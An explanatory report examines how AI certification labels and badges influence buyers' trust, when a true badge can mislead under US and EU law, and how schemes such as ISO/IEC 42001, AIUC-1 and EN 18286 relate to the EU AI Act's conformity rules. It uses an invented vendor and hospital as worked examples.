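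The other comparison is between two studies by the same researcher. The earlier one, an experiment with 102 participants reported in Pfeuffer's *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (2026), used the same kind of traffic light for data security and privacy alone. General trust in the product rose with the label's level in much the same pattern as with the later label, which claimed to cover all seven criteria. If a narrow label and a broad one produce similar trust, readers may not be paying much attention to scope. However, the earlier study showed plain icons where the later one showed product pictures and brand logos, and nobody has shown both labels to the same people. Privacy is also a legitimate part of trusting a voice assistant, so a privacy label may reasonably raise general trust.

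A label's effect may not spread to everything associated with the product. Pfeuffer asked participants to rate the brands whose logos had appeared next to the products, and the traffic light made no difference to those ratings. However, each brand appeared with a label only once, and Pfeuffer notes that a single pairing is rarely enough for people to associate the two. Vendors show their badges many times in brochures, web pages and sales presentations, so the result may not apply to them.

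### Evidence by analogy

One food study asked people directly about a quality the label doesn't cover. *The "Organic" Path to Obesity?* (Schuldt and Schwarz, 2010) described the same biscuits to some people as organic and to others as conventional. People judged the organic biscuits to be lower in calories than other brands and fit to eat more often, although organic rules govern how farmers grow the ingredients, not how many calories the food contains. In a later part of the study, participants were more forgiving of a dieter who skipped exercise after an organic dessert than after an ordinary one.

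The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found something similar in a study it commissioned before it last revised its advice on environmental marketing. Many people who saw a product described only as "green" or "eco-friendly" inferred specific benefits that the seller had not mentioned.

Both findings apply to AI labels by analogy, and the analogy fits some buyers better than others. A member of the public who sees a seal on an AI app has about as much time and knowledge as a shopper choosing biscuits. Both also infer one good quality from another that feels related, and "safety tested" and "medically accurate" seem at least as closely related as "organic" and "low in calories". A hospital, by contrast, spends months on a purchase and can demand the test report. But buyers of AI often cannot find the error rate anywhere, whereas shoppers can read the calories on the packet.

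### From trust to purchase

Nobody in these studies bought anything. Pfeuffer asked how much more participants would pay for a product with a higher label than for one with a lower label, and they offered more when the gap was wider. De Almeida and colleagues asked about intention to use. The products in both studies were hypothetical, and people can overstate what they would pay when they do not have to spend the money. In the MyJob scenario, participants imagined themselves as job applicants. Applicants do not choose the software an employer uses to sort applications, so "intention to use" there means something closer to willingness to put up with it.

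The last two columns of the table above matter more to vendors. People who had just seen a labelled system rated the next, unlabelled one about 0.3 points lower on both competence and intention to use than people who had seen no label. The drop in goodwill was too small to distinguish from chance. De Almeida and colleagues cite earlier work on sustainability labels that found a similar contrast. If this holds in a real market, a vendor without a badge is at a disadvantage as soon as a competitor gets one, whatever the quality of its product. This would happen in settings like Aldermoor's shortlist, where Pennick, with three badges, appears next to companies that have one or none.

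The experiment made the contrast sharper than most markets do, since participants read that the second system "has not received a certification label". Sellers do not announce missing certificates in their brochures. Pfeuffer found that people treat unlabelled products as average, which suggests that many would not notice a missing label unless they were told.

A label might also affect what people do after the purchase. A second summary by OwnYourAI describes *Certified But Imperfect*, an experiment with 644 participants in which people about to use a certified system reported slightly less vigilance than those about to use an uncertified one (3.67 against 3.87 on the researchers' scale). The difference faded once they had used the system, and mistakes by a certified system disappointed people more than mistakes by an uncertified one. As with the interviews, this is a vendor's account of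 somebody else's research. If it is accurate, a nurse at Aldermoor would be slightly less likely to check the chatbot's answers in its first days, when nobody yet knows how it behaves with the hospital's own leaflets.

### Buyers who do this for a living

None of this research involved procurement teams. Participants answered as patients, job applicants, listeners and fridge owners, so the evidence about professional buyers is mostly indirect.

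They do ask for certificates, and their requests largely determine which products companies put forward for ISO/IEC 42001. Whether they then read the scope statement is unknown. One OpenAI customer asked on a forum whether all the company's certifications applied to the API, but a single post doesn't show how common such questions are. If a tender form has only the question "Do you hold ISO/IEC 42001? Yes/No", Pennick could truthfully answer yes because it has a certificate for its dictation tool, and the buyer would accept that answer without having read the certificate at all.

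Pfeuffer's results give reason to doubt that knowledge protects buyers. Participants who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly trusted products with a green traffic light more, and those with a red light less, than other participants did. Pfeuffer advises caution, since some ratings may already have been close to the bottom of the scale. Knowledge was also self-reported, so the measure may have identified confident people rather than informed ones. But if expertise made people discount a label whose basis nobody had explained, these participants should have reacted less strongly to the traffic light than others did.

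The experts interviewed by Gaballah and colleagues sound more like careful buyers. OwnYourAI reports that they wanted certifiers to check a system again whenever it was updated, while lay users were content with a yearly review. For medical systems that support decisions, the experts wanted certifiers to assess the doctor and the AI working together. Aldermoor's badges are weak on both points. But the fifteen interviewees were thinking about certification because a researcher had asked them to, and a purchasing department with forty tenders to review may be less careful.

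The other figures come from the certification industry. BSI, which sells AI assessments, cites a finding that 67 per cent of business leaders trust externally validated AI tools more. Even if accurate, this figure measures only attitudes. "Externally validated" could mean a laboratory test, a management audit or a consultant's letter, and a leader who trusts all three equally reads too much into at least one of them. To learn whether the trust is well placed, researchers would need to show the same leaders a certificate with a narrow scope and ask what it covers.

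Certifiers can run informative surveys if they include a check on the answers. The certification company Amtivo showed people in Britain ten established trust marks and three it had invented, including the "UK Plumbing Assessment Scheme", or UKPAS, which is one letter away from UKAS, the real accreditation body. It reports that one in three fell for the fakes. If a third of people claim to know or trust a scheme that does not exist, a similar share may be guessing about the real ones, and any survey without fakes will overstate how well known its marks are. Amtivo has an interest in the result, since a public that is easily fooled seems to need better certification. The survey also tested only whether people can spot a real mark, not whether they know what it covers.

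Better evidence would not be hard to collect. Vendors that keep certificates behind a login could count how many customers open the file. A researcher could read a few hundred published tenders and record how often buyers ask for the scope as well as the certificate. The most direct test would be to give procurement staff a realistic set of documents in which the certificate covers a different product from the one on offer, and count how many notice.

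### When a true badge misleads in law

Courts and regulators can act against a label that is true but misleading. The FTC treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choice. The FTC judges an advertisement aimed at a specialised audience from that audience's point of view.

The US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) *Green Guides*, last revised in 2012, judge environmental seals by what they convey to consumers. A seal that does not convey the basis for the certification probably implies that the product is good for the environment in general. Sellers can hardly ever prove such a broad claim, so the FTC tells them not to use these seals without clear and prominent wording that limits the claim to specific benefits. In one of its examples, an independent and competent certifier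 evaluates 35 attributes of a window cleaner and awards it a seal reading "Environment Approved". The FTC still considers the seal likely to be deceptive, because it implies broader benefits than an evaluation of 35 attributes could support. Sellers with a third-party certificate must still be able to back up whatever the seal reasonably conveys.

The guides cover only environmental claims, including those made to businesses, and are advice, not binding rules. But they interpret the FTC Act's general ban on deceptive practices, which also covers AI products, so the same reasoning could apply to Pennick. "Independently safety tested" names a laboratory but doesn't give the basis for the claim. By analogy with the window cleaner, it implies that the chatbot is safe in general, which no laboratory report could establish. "AIUC-1 certified" and "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" are harder cases because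 each names a document, and Pennick could argue that a professional buyer is expected to know it or look it up. But a buyer who doesn't recognise the code learns no more from it about what was checked than from a green leaf.

European law approaches the matter through what the seller leaves out. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a trader misleads by omission if it leaves out material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, and if the consumer is likely to decide differently as a result. Hiding the information, or giving it in an unclear or ambiguous way, counts as omitting it. Regulators have to allow for the limits of the medium, so a logo on a phone screen may say less than a brochure. A neighbouring article covers information that is factually correct but deceives through its overall presentation. The directive also bans displaying a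 trust mark without authorisation, but that would not catch Pennick, whose badges are genuine. (The EU's newer rules on sustainability labels do not reach AI badges either.)

Suppose that Pennick's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate still covers only its dictation tool, but the badge is on the front of the chatbot brochure. Every word in the brochure is true, but a reader will connect the badge with the chatbot. The certificate's scope is material because the certificate is no evidence about the chatbot, and the brochure has room for a sentence stating that scope. If Pennick sold the chatbot directly to patients, this would be a strong case under either article.

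Aldermoor is in a weaker position because the directive protects consumers, and a hospital is not one. A separate EU directive covers advertising between businesses. It prohibits advertising that deceives or is likely to deceive the people it addresses and could affect their economic behaviour. It has no detailed rule on omissions like the consumer directive's, so the hospital would have to show that the presentation as a whole was deceptive. British law has its own versions of both sets of rules. Pennick's best defence would be that a hospital with a procurement department could have asked for the certificate, and that defence might well succeed.

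All of these tests depend on what readers take a badge to mean, and that is where the AI studies offer the least evidence. A regulator can judge the overall impression itself, but a contested case would probably need a survey of the relevant buyers, and at present neither side could cite one. Pennick can avoid the dispute by printing the limits next to the badge. For the laboratory's badge, this would be enough: "Tested before release, version 3, for harmful and abusive answers. The tests did not cover medical accuracy or documents added by customers."

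## How do individual schemes relate to master standards and to the EU AI Act?

Vendors often cite a well-known document to explain a less familiar badge. Suppose that Pennick prints "Aligned with ISO/IEC 42001, NIST and the EU AI Act" under its three badges. ISO/IEC 42001 and the risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, are master standards, meaning broad documents that narrower schemes build on. The EU AI Act is a law. "Aligned" could describe anything from a quick read of these documents to a full audit against any of them, so the hospital's buyer has to find out what work supports the claim.

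### From direct certification to a bare citation

The closest link is direct certification. A certification body audits a company against the master standard itself, as LRQA did for ANS with ISO/IEC 42001, and the certificate names that standard.

Some schemes add requirements to a master standard. At the second level of STAR for AI, the Cloud Security Alliance supplements the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with questions from its own catalogue, the AI Controls Matrix. The first edition of the matrix, from July 2025, has 243 control objectives in 18 domains. Outside auditors assess the company for the ISO certificate, but the answers to the added questions may be self-reported, so a buyer who chooses a vendor because of them has reason to ask who checked them.

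AIUC-1 has a looser connection to the master standards. AIUC wrote its own requirements for agents and publishes tables, called crosswalks, that pair them with other documents, including ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework and the EU AI Act. An agent that passes is certified only to AIUC-1, because the auditors work from AIUC's requirements and not from the other documents. The AI Controls Matrix also has crosswalks, so one scheme can add to one master standard and map to several more.

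A scheme or a vendor can also just cite a master standard. This is easy to do with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, because, as CEPA notes, it is voluntary and has no official certification comparable to that for ISO/IEC 42001. The framework lists 72 specific outcomes under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). One outcome is that a company measures how well a system performs in conditions similar to those in which people will use it. The framework does not set how well the system must perform, and companies choose which outcomes to pursue. A badge reading "NIST AI RMF certified" therefore means that some other body has turned the guidance into its own pass-or-fail criteria, as BSI did for its risk management assessment. A vendor that writes "follows the NIST framework" without naming a certifier may have only a policy document that mentions it.

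### Eighty per cent mapped, 15 per cent met

Crosswalks cause the most confusion because they produce percentages. For example, a chatbot scheme might have 50 requirements and a master standard 100. If 40 of the scheme's 50 requirements have a counterpart in the master standard, the scheme owner might advertise it as "80 per cent mapped".

Several of the scheme's 40 requirements correspond to the same requirement in the master standard, so together they address only 25 of its 100. Ten of those 25 matches are partial. For example, the scheme might require a written incident plan, while the master standard requires a plan, trained staff and a yearly exercise. A company that passes the scheme meets the other 15 in full.

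| What the buyer might want to know | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme requirements with a counterpart in the master standard | 40 of 50 | 80% |
| Master-standard requirements the scheme touches | 25 of 100 | 25% |
| Master-standard requirements the scheme fully satisfies | 15 of 100 | 15% |
| Master-standard requirements the scheme leaves untouched | 75 of 100 | 75% |

The advertised figure correctly measures how much of the scheme resembles the master standard, but a buyer will probably read it as the share of the master standard that the vendor has met. That vendor would still have to work on 85 requirements, in whole or in part, before it could pass an audit against the master standard.

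The table also doesn't show that a company certified to the master standard meets the whole scheme. Ten of the scheme's 50 requirements have no counterpart among the master standard's 100, so the certificate is evidence for at most 40. It may be evidence for fewer, because the scheme could be more demanding on some of those 40. For example, AIUC-1 calls for outside testers every three months, while a company can satisfy ISO/IEC 42001 with tests it runs itself.

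Chains of crosswalks are worse, because a scheme and a law can each match part of a master standard without matching each other. Suppose that 60 of the master standard's 100 requirements correspond to duties in some law. The 15 requirements that the chatbot scheme fully satisfies could all be among the other 40, in which case the scheme would not fully satisfy any requirement that bears on the law.

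Even a perfect match between two standards doesn't help if the certificates cover different products. For example, Pennick's ISO certificate could cover its dictation tool while its AIUC-1 certificate covers the chatbot.

A crosswalk is useful when it identifies the gaps between schemes. For its older Cloud Controls Matrix, the Cloud Security Alliance publishes mappings that mark each pair as having no gap, a partial gap or a full gap. Buyers can ask for the same detail from any vendor that quotes a percentage, and can also ask which editions were compared and who judged the matches. Scheme owners usually judge their own, and they have a reason to be generous. The editions matter because a crosswalk can go out of date before the certificate does. Crosswalks should be used to save work, for example by helping a company see where it might reuse an impact assessment from one audit in another.

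Legislators can turn a mapping into true equivalence, but they do it narrowly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), generally known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. One amendment concerns the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products. If a high-risk AI system meets that law's essential security requirements, and the maker's declaration of conformity shows it, the authorities treat the system as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements too. The rule doesn't work in reverse, and it covers only cybersecurity, not accuracy, which is in the same article of the AI Act.

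### How a standard acquires legal effect in the EU

The AI Act puts its heaviest demands on "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as sorting job applications or assessing creditworthiness. Others are products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts, or safety components of those products. Articles 8 to 15 set requirements for the system, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system.

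These articles are written in general terms, and harmonised standards supply the detail. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, to write them. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it reviews the finished standard and, if the review is positive, adopts a decision to publish the reference in the EU's Official Journal. Article 40 attaches the presumption of conformity only after publication. Authorities then presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. The presumption is rebuttable, so an authority that finds a system dangerous can still act. Use of the standard is voluntary, but a provider that uses another method must show that it meets the law without the help of the presumption.

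According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, each cited standard has an annex that maps the Act's legal requirements to clauses in the standard. This annex is a crosswalk with three features that ordinary crosswalks lack. It runs from the law to the standard, so readers can see which legal duties have no matching clause. The Commission, which did not write the standard, assesses it before citing it. The standard has legal effect only for the requirements it covers.

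ISO/IEC 42001 did not go through this process. Adam Leon Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the final text of the Act. CEN and CENELEC wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, for Article 17. A vendor with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may be well prepared for the Act, but the certificate gives no presumption of conformity with any part of it.

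### EN 18286 in the Official Journal

The Commission has now cited EN 18286. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, following Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), from the law firm Arthur Cox, confirms the decision and calls EN 18286 the first harmonised standard in support of the Act.

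BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), a press release of 23 July, described the British edition as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". The claim was premature, because the citation took effect 83 days later. It was also too broad, because Arthur Cox describes the presumption as covering Article 17 and not the Act as a whole.

Article 17 covers one of the ten areas in which the Commission asked for standards. The others include risk management, the quality of datasets, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. EN 18286 deals with quality management, including how providers monitor a system after sale. Pennick could therefore follow EN 18286 in full and get no presumption that its chatbot is accurate enough.

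The legal wording leaves unclear whether the presumption covers Article 17. The European Commission's standardisation request describes it as covering Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for systems, whereas Article 17 places a duty on the provider. However, the Omnibus, in a new passage about future standards, refers to a presumption for both groups of articles, and it is hard to see why the Commission would cite a quality management standard if the presumption did not extend to Article 17. Arthur Cox's reading is therefore probably right, though a provider in a dispute would want its own lawyer's opinion.

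A provider gains the presumption of conformity by following the standard, whether or not it holds a certificate. A certification body can audit a company against EN 18286, and the audit may be good evidence that the company follows the standard. But a certificate covers no more of the Act than the standard does.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 against Article 17

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the new standard as one for organisations that provide AI systems, in any sector. ISO/IEC 42001 also covers organisations that use AI, so ANS could obtain a certificate as a user of Microsoft's Copilot. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company decides which risks it will accept and which controls it will apply, while Article 17 of the EU AI Act has a fixed list of 13 elements that every provider of a high-risk system needs.

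In webinar material, BSI (2026) compared existing standards with the article on six points: compliance strategy, design and testing, data, monitoring after sale, incident reports and dealings with authorities. The table uses BSI's findings for those points. The other ISO/IEC 42001 entries come from that standard's clauses and controls, and the last column is based on the wording of the Act, which EN 18286 is meant to support.

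| Element of Article 17 | ISO/IEC 42001 | What EN 18286 has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy for complying with the Act | No counterpart | A route through conformity assessment and a procedure for handling changes |
| Design and design verification | Requirements for the process; selectable controls | Procedures applied to each high-risk system |
| Quality control during development | Selectable life-cycle controls | The same, as a fixed duty |
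| Testing before, during and after development | Requirements for the process; selectable controls | Set procedures for each system and how often they run |
| Technical specifications | The company sets its own | Standards applied, and other means where harmonised standards leave gaps |
| Data management | Selectable controls | Procedures from collection to retention |
| Risk management | Assessment against the company's own criteria | The system that Article 9 prescribes, aimed at health, safety and fundamental rights |
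| Monitoring after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's performance | Monitoring of each product under Article 72 |
| Reports of serious incidents | No counterpart | Reports to authorities under Article 73 |
| Dealings with authorities and notified bodies | No counterpart | Procedures for these contacts |
| Record-keeping | Controlled documents and records | Records of everything relevant to compliance |
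| Resources | Resources for AI work | The same, with measures to keep supplies secure |
| Accountability | Assigned roles and responsibilities | Responsibility for each element on this list |

The three elements without a counterpart all involve the state. A voluntary management standard for worldwide use isn't written for a particular regulator, so it makes sense that it leaves out reports to market surveillance authorities. ISO/IEC 42001 covers most of the other elements but makes the duties more flexible. For example, a company can leave out a data control if it gives a reason, whereas Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to have procedures for managing data. The Omnibus does let providers scale those procedures to the size of their organisation.

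BSI concludes that EN 18286 adds requirements for providers and does not replace ISO/IEC 42001. BSI sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification and so benefits if customers need both standards, but the table supports its conclusion. CEPA expects companies to adopt both, the ISO standard as a commercial credential that customers recognise everywhere and the European one for its legal effect. A provider that already holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should be able to reuse its roles, records and much of its risk work, but will have to build the parts that deal with the authorities from scratch.

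### Who assesses a high-risk system

In the EU AI Act, conformity assessment is the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale. Under Article 43, the provider does this check alone for most high-risk uses, though many buyers assume that an outside body does it.

| Kind of system | Who carries out the assessment | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use, other than biometrics (recruitment, credit, education and others) | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
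| High-risk biometrics | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Product, or safety component of a product, under EU safety law (medical devices, toys, lifts and others) | Whoever the product law names, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

In a self-assessment, the provider checks its quality management system against Article 17 and its technical documentation against the requirements for the system. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity and keeps the documents for the authorities. In ISO's vocabulary this is a first-party statement, like Pennick's affirmation of its own principles, but a false EU declaration can bring a fine.

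Where the Act requires a notified body, that body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation before issuing a certificate. The certificate lasts up to four years for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and up to five for products. BSI's biometric pilot is a trial run of this procedure and has no legal effect. Under the Omnibus, authorities use codes for kinds of products, biometric systems and underlying technologies to specify what each body may assess. A code for biometrics does not authorise a body to assess medical devices, so a buyer should check the body's codes as well as its name.

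Notified bodies under existing product laws, such as those for medical devices, may also assess compliance with the AI Act's requirements if the authorities have already examined their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

The shortage of harmonised standards limits the use of self-assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. The Omnibus keeps that option for products containing high-risk AI, but only if harmonised standards or the Commission's specifications also cover all the Act's requirements for the system. EN 18286 covers none of those requirements, only a duty on the provider. Unless more standards or specifications arrive by August 2028, manufacturers relying on this option will need an outside body to assess their products. The shortage also prevents providers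 of biometric systems from assessing their own systems.

Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a high-risk product stays in that category even if its maker follows harmonised standards and checks the product itself. Some manufacturers had hoped this route would take their products out of the category, but the choice of procedure only affects who does the checking.

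Suppose Pennick also sells its chatbot to hospitals in Ireland, where the Act applies. A chatbot that answers questions about visiting hours is almost certainly not high-risk. One that tells patients whether to keep taking a tablet before surgery may well be a medical device, because it gives information for a decision about treatment, and software of that kind usually has to be assessed by a notified body. It would then be high-risk under the AI Act from August 2028. The classification therefore depends largely on the purpose Pennick states for the product, and a hospital should compare that statement with its planned use.

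### What the CE mark shows

The provider of a high-risk system puts the CE mark on it after the conformity assessment to declare that it meets the requirements of the AI Act and of any other EU law that requires the mark. For software supplied digitally, the mark can be digital if users can easily reach it through the interface or a machine-readable code. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number appears beside the mark.

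A CE mark without a number will often mean that nobody outside the company has checked the system. A number means that a notified body examined what the law required it to examine. Neither mark shows that a public authority approved the product, that the product is better than a competitor's, or that it works with a particular hospital's leaflets. A mark on a recruitment system would not show how often it makes mistakes, but the provider has to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, so those are more useful to ask for than the mark.

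Until the AI Act's postponed dates arrive, a CE mark on an AI product will usually refer to other laws. A scanner with AI software sold today may carry the mark under medical device law, and the vendor could truthfully mention it in the same sentence as the AI Act. Systems outside the high-risk category get no CE mark under the AI Act, so a scheduling tool without one is no cause for concern.

The mark also does not apply to the model inside a system. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) summarises the separate duties of general-purpose model developers, who must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Developers can sign codes of practice to help show that they comply, but the Omnibus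 makes clear that the codes do not give a presumption of conformity. If Pennick writes that its chatbot is "built on an AI Act-compliant model", the claim is about another company's compliance and does not show whether Pennick's own system meets the requirements.

### When a change requires a new assessment

Pennick, an invented example, replaces its model every 42 days, so the rule on changes matters more to it than the initial assessment does. Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change after the system goes on sale that the provider did not foresee in the initial assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose.

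If Pennick corrects a spelling mistake in the chatbot's greeting, nothing relevant changes. If Pennick adds a function that decides which patients need urgent care, the intended purpose changes and the system needs a new assessment. Replacing the model is a harder case, but Pennick could plan for it in the initial assessment by writing down which properties may change, which tests each new model has to pass and what results would stop the release. A replacement within those limits is then a change that Pennick foresaw. A replacement that falls outside them and makes the medical answers less accurate would be a substantial modification.

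This rule suits software better than an expiry date or AIUC-1's quarterly calendar because it ties the new check to the change itself. Its weakness is that the provider normally makes the first judgement about whether a change is substantial. If a notified body issued the certificate, the provider must also report to that body any change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. If the provider assessed itself, no outside body reviews its judgement unless an authority looks into it.

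Systems already on the market when the requirements take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly. According to the Omnibus's recitals, a system qualifies if the provider sold or first put into service a unit of the same type and model before then, and later units of the same design are also exempt. A recruitment system that goes on sale in November 2027 and never changes could therefore remain on sale for years without a conformity assessment. The exemption is of little use for a product that changes every few weeks. Legal 500 notes that systems meant for public authorities face a stricter rule, which could matter for public hospitals.

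### Why the dates moved

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those under product law. The recitals give two main reasons for the delay, which are that the standards and guidance were late and that the national authorities responsible for enforcement were not in place on time. Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension, because the new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready.

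Because of the delay, no vendor has yet had to meet Article 17. A claim of "full compliance with the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements" in a brochure from December 2026 refers to preparation for requirements that do not become mandatory for another year. The preparation may be genuine, but buyers usually have only the provider's own account as evidence of it.

### One master standard for everybody

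If crosswalks mislead and vendors have to prepare for several regimes at once, a single standard looks attractive because it could save a lot of work. Suppose a vendor needs three certificates from schemes with 50 requirements each, 30 of which are common to all three. It now prepares evidence 150 times. If the 30 common requirements were in one master standard, and every certification body accepted a single audit of them, that would fall to 90. CEPA points out that small vendors would benefit most, since they may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors, while large companies can handle the duplicate work.

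Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, a report with funding from Google's charitable arm, say there are so many frameworks that companies do not know which ones to comply with or whom to hire to check their compliance. The researchers prefer overlapping, consistent sets of rules to a single set. They also describe a dilemma for anyone writing new rules, since departing from existing rules adds complexity but may improve on them, while copying them keeps things simpler but entrenches any flaws.

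Sharing a master standard does not make products comparable, which weakens the comparability argument for having one. A hospital cannot compare two vendors by their ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, because each vendor chose its own scope, controls and level of acceptable risk. To compare two chatbots, the hospital needs the same test and the same pass mark for both. A master standard covers many kinds of product, so it cannot contain that test or pass mark.

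ISO/IEC 42001, the master standard, has to suit a company that uses a coding assistant as well as one that sells a medical chatbot, so it cannot set a limit on wrong answers about medication. This generality is the main objection to the standard. It is a good reason not to rely on a master standard alone, but not a reason to do without one.

The critics' best evidence is about speed. The Commission first requested standards for the AI Act in 2023, and the first citation came in October 2026, after the requirements it supports were originally due to apply. Legislators postponed the law partly because the standards were late. AIUC, which does not answer to a committee of national delegates, publishes a new edition every quarter. The drawback is that it does not have to reconcile as many interests before publishing.

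The claim that large firms dominate is harder to assess. Committee work takes years of expert time, and a large company can spare an engineer more easily than a patients' group can. For EN 18286, there is some evidence against the claim. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in European standards work, contributed from the beginning and argued for clear requirements, though this does not show how often it succeeded. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency about how the standards bodies develop AI standards. Outsiders could test the claim if they could see who took part and what they proposed. Without such records, they have to trust either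 the critics or the standards bodies. Private schemes have the same problem, because a scheme's owner may be a single company with a product to sell.

It is probably better to have one shared standard for what all AI companies have in common, such as responsibilities, records, incident handling and control of changes, and narrow schemes on top that set tests and limits for one kind of product. The EU is moving in this direction. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request standards that serve both the AI Act and existing product laws, so that a medical device maker, for example, does not have to prove the same thing twice. It also lets the Commission lift individual AI Act requirements where a product law already gives equal protection. The first such decisions are due by 2 August 2027.

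The arrangement works only if a narrow scheme identifies the parts of the master standard it relies on and leaves them to the master standard's auditors. For example, several of AIUC-1's accountability requirements cover matters that an ISO/IEC 42001 audit also examines. If AIUC checked that the audit's scope included the agent in question and then accepted the audit for those requirements, Pennick would pay for the work only once. The testers could then focus on the chatbot's answers, where a general standard is least useful to the hospital.

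## How many AI labels are there, and does their number do harm?

Nobody appears to have published a census of AI assurance labels, so their number is unknown. Several new schemes appeared in 2026, and there will be many if narrow schemes are to build on shared standards. Experience in older markets suggests that having many labels does harm mainly when buyers cannot tell strict ones from lax ones, and that a single lax label can do a lot of damage.

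### What the existing counts measure

Two published counts cover something close to AI labels. The larger, *Coalition Chaos* (2026), maps 18 initiatives on AI security and comes from Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents. The 18 include older bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, and Zenity says "at least six" initiatives launched between April and August 2026. Most of the 18 write frameworks, share information about threats or build tools. Seven work on the security of AI agents, and only two or three work on certification and compliance.

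Zenity finds no visible contact between most of the seven groups working on agents, and expects them to produce incompatible standards unless they start to coordinate. Google and Microsoft each take part in ten of the 18 initiatives and Anthropic in eight, so a vendor could display the logos of many alliances. Membership is not evidence that anyone has checked the vendor's products. Willing (2026), in *AI Cybersecurity Needs Collective Defense, But Multiplying Alliances Risk Confusing Enterprise Buyers*, expects companies to have trouble choosing between these alliances.

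PetaPixel's *The Race to Find a Universal ‘No AI’ Logo is On* (2026) reports a smaller count by the BBC, which found at least eight initiatives that offer labels such as "Proudly Human". These labels state that people made a book, film or website without AI, which has no bearing on whether any AI system is safe.

IAF CertSearch lists accredited certificates and the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR Registry lists companies, so neither would show how many schemes exist. A census of schemes would also need a rule for what to include, and the count varies greatly with the rule, even within one sector of one country.

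### Healthcare AI in the United States

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a clinician-founded non-profit, once promoted a nationwide network of laboratories to check healthcare AI. Fierce Healthcare, a trade publication, reports that the proposal is no longer being developed. Several organisations have since started or announced their own programmes.

The word "accreditation" can confuse outsiders. American health bodies use it for an approval they give to a hospital, an insurer or a company. ISO would call that approval a certificate and the body that gives it a certification body.

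| Programme | Who or what it covers | What it relies on | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission, Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare | Hospitals and other care organisations | A review against five areas | Open since 2026 |
| URAC, track for users | Organisations that use health AI | A review against URAC's standards | Open since September 2025 |
| URAC, track for developers | Companies that build health AI | A review against URAC's standards | Open since September 2025 |
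| National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA) | Health insurers | Part of a wider accreditation survey | Surveys from July 2027 |
| American College of Radiology, ARCH-AI | Radiology sites | The site's own attestation | Open since June 2024 |
| American College of Radiology, formal accreditation | Radiology practices | Still in development | Approval expected in spring 2027 |
| Consumer Technology Association (CTA), predictive AI standard | Health AI products | The developer's own declaration, with no badge | Published in September 2025 |

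Two organisations, the Joint Commission and URAC, now award an AI certificate after their own review. Organisations can display four labels today: the Joint Commission's, one for each of URAC's two tracks, and ARCH-AI for radiology sites. Counting every row in the table gives seven.

The Joint Commission, which sets standards for American healthcare organisations, announced in June 2025 that it would work with CHAI on guidance and a certificate (Joint Commission, 2025). The certificate followed in 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* lists its five areas: governance, data management, reduction of risk and bias, monitoring of safety and effectiveness, and transparency with staff training. The article also reports that any healthcare organisation may apply. However, Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance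 Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* describes a programme for hospitals and health systems, so a clinic or pharmacy should check that it is eligible before preparing an application.

URAC has accredited healthcare organisations for 35 years. Its standards for users of AI include a management plan, tests where staff will use the AI, a check that it suits the patients there, staff training, and disclosure that AI is in use. Its standards for developers cover data, testing before release, drift (a decline in performance as conditions change), and disclosure of the limits of their system's performance. These standards are from *URAC Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare (AIHC) Accreditation* (Griffin, 2026), a presentation to American legislators by URAC's chief executive.

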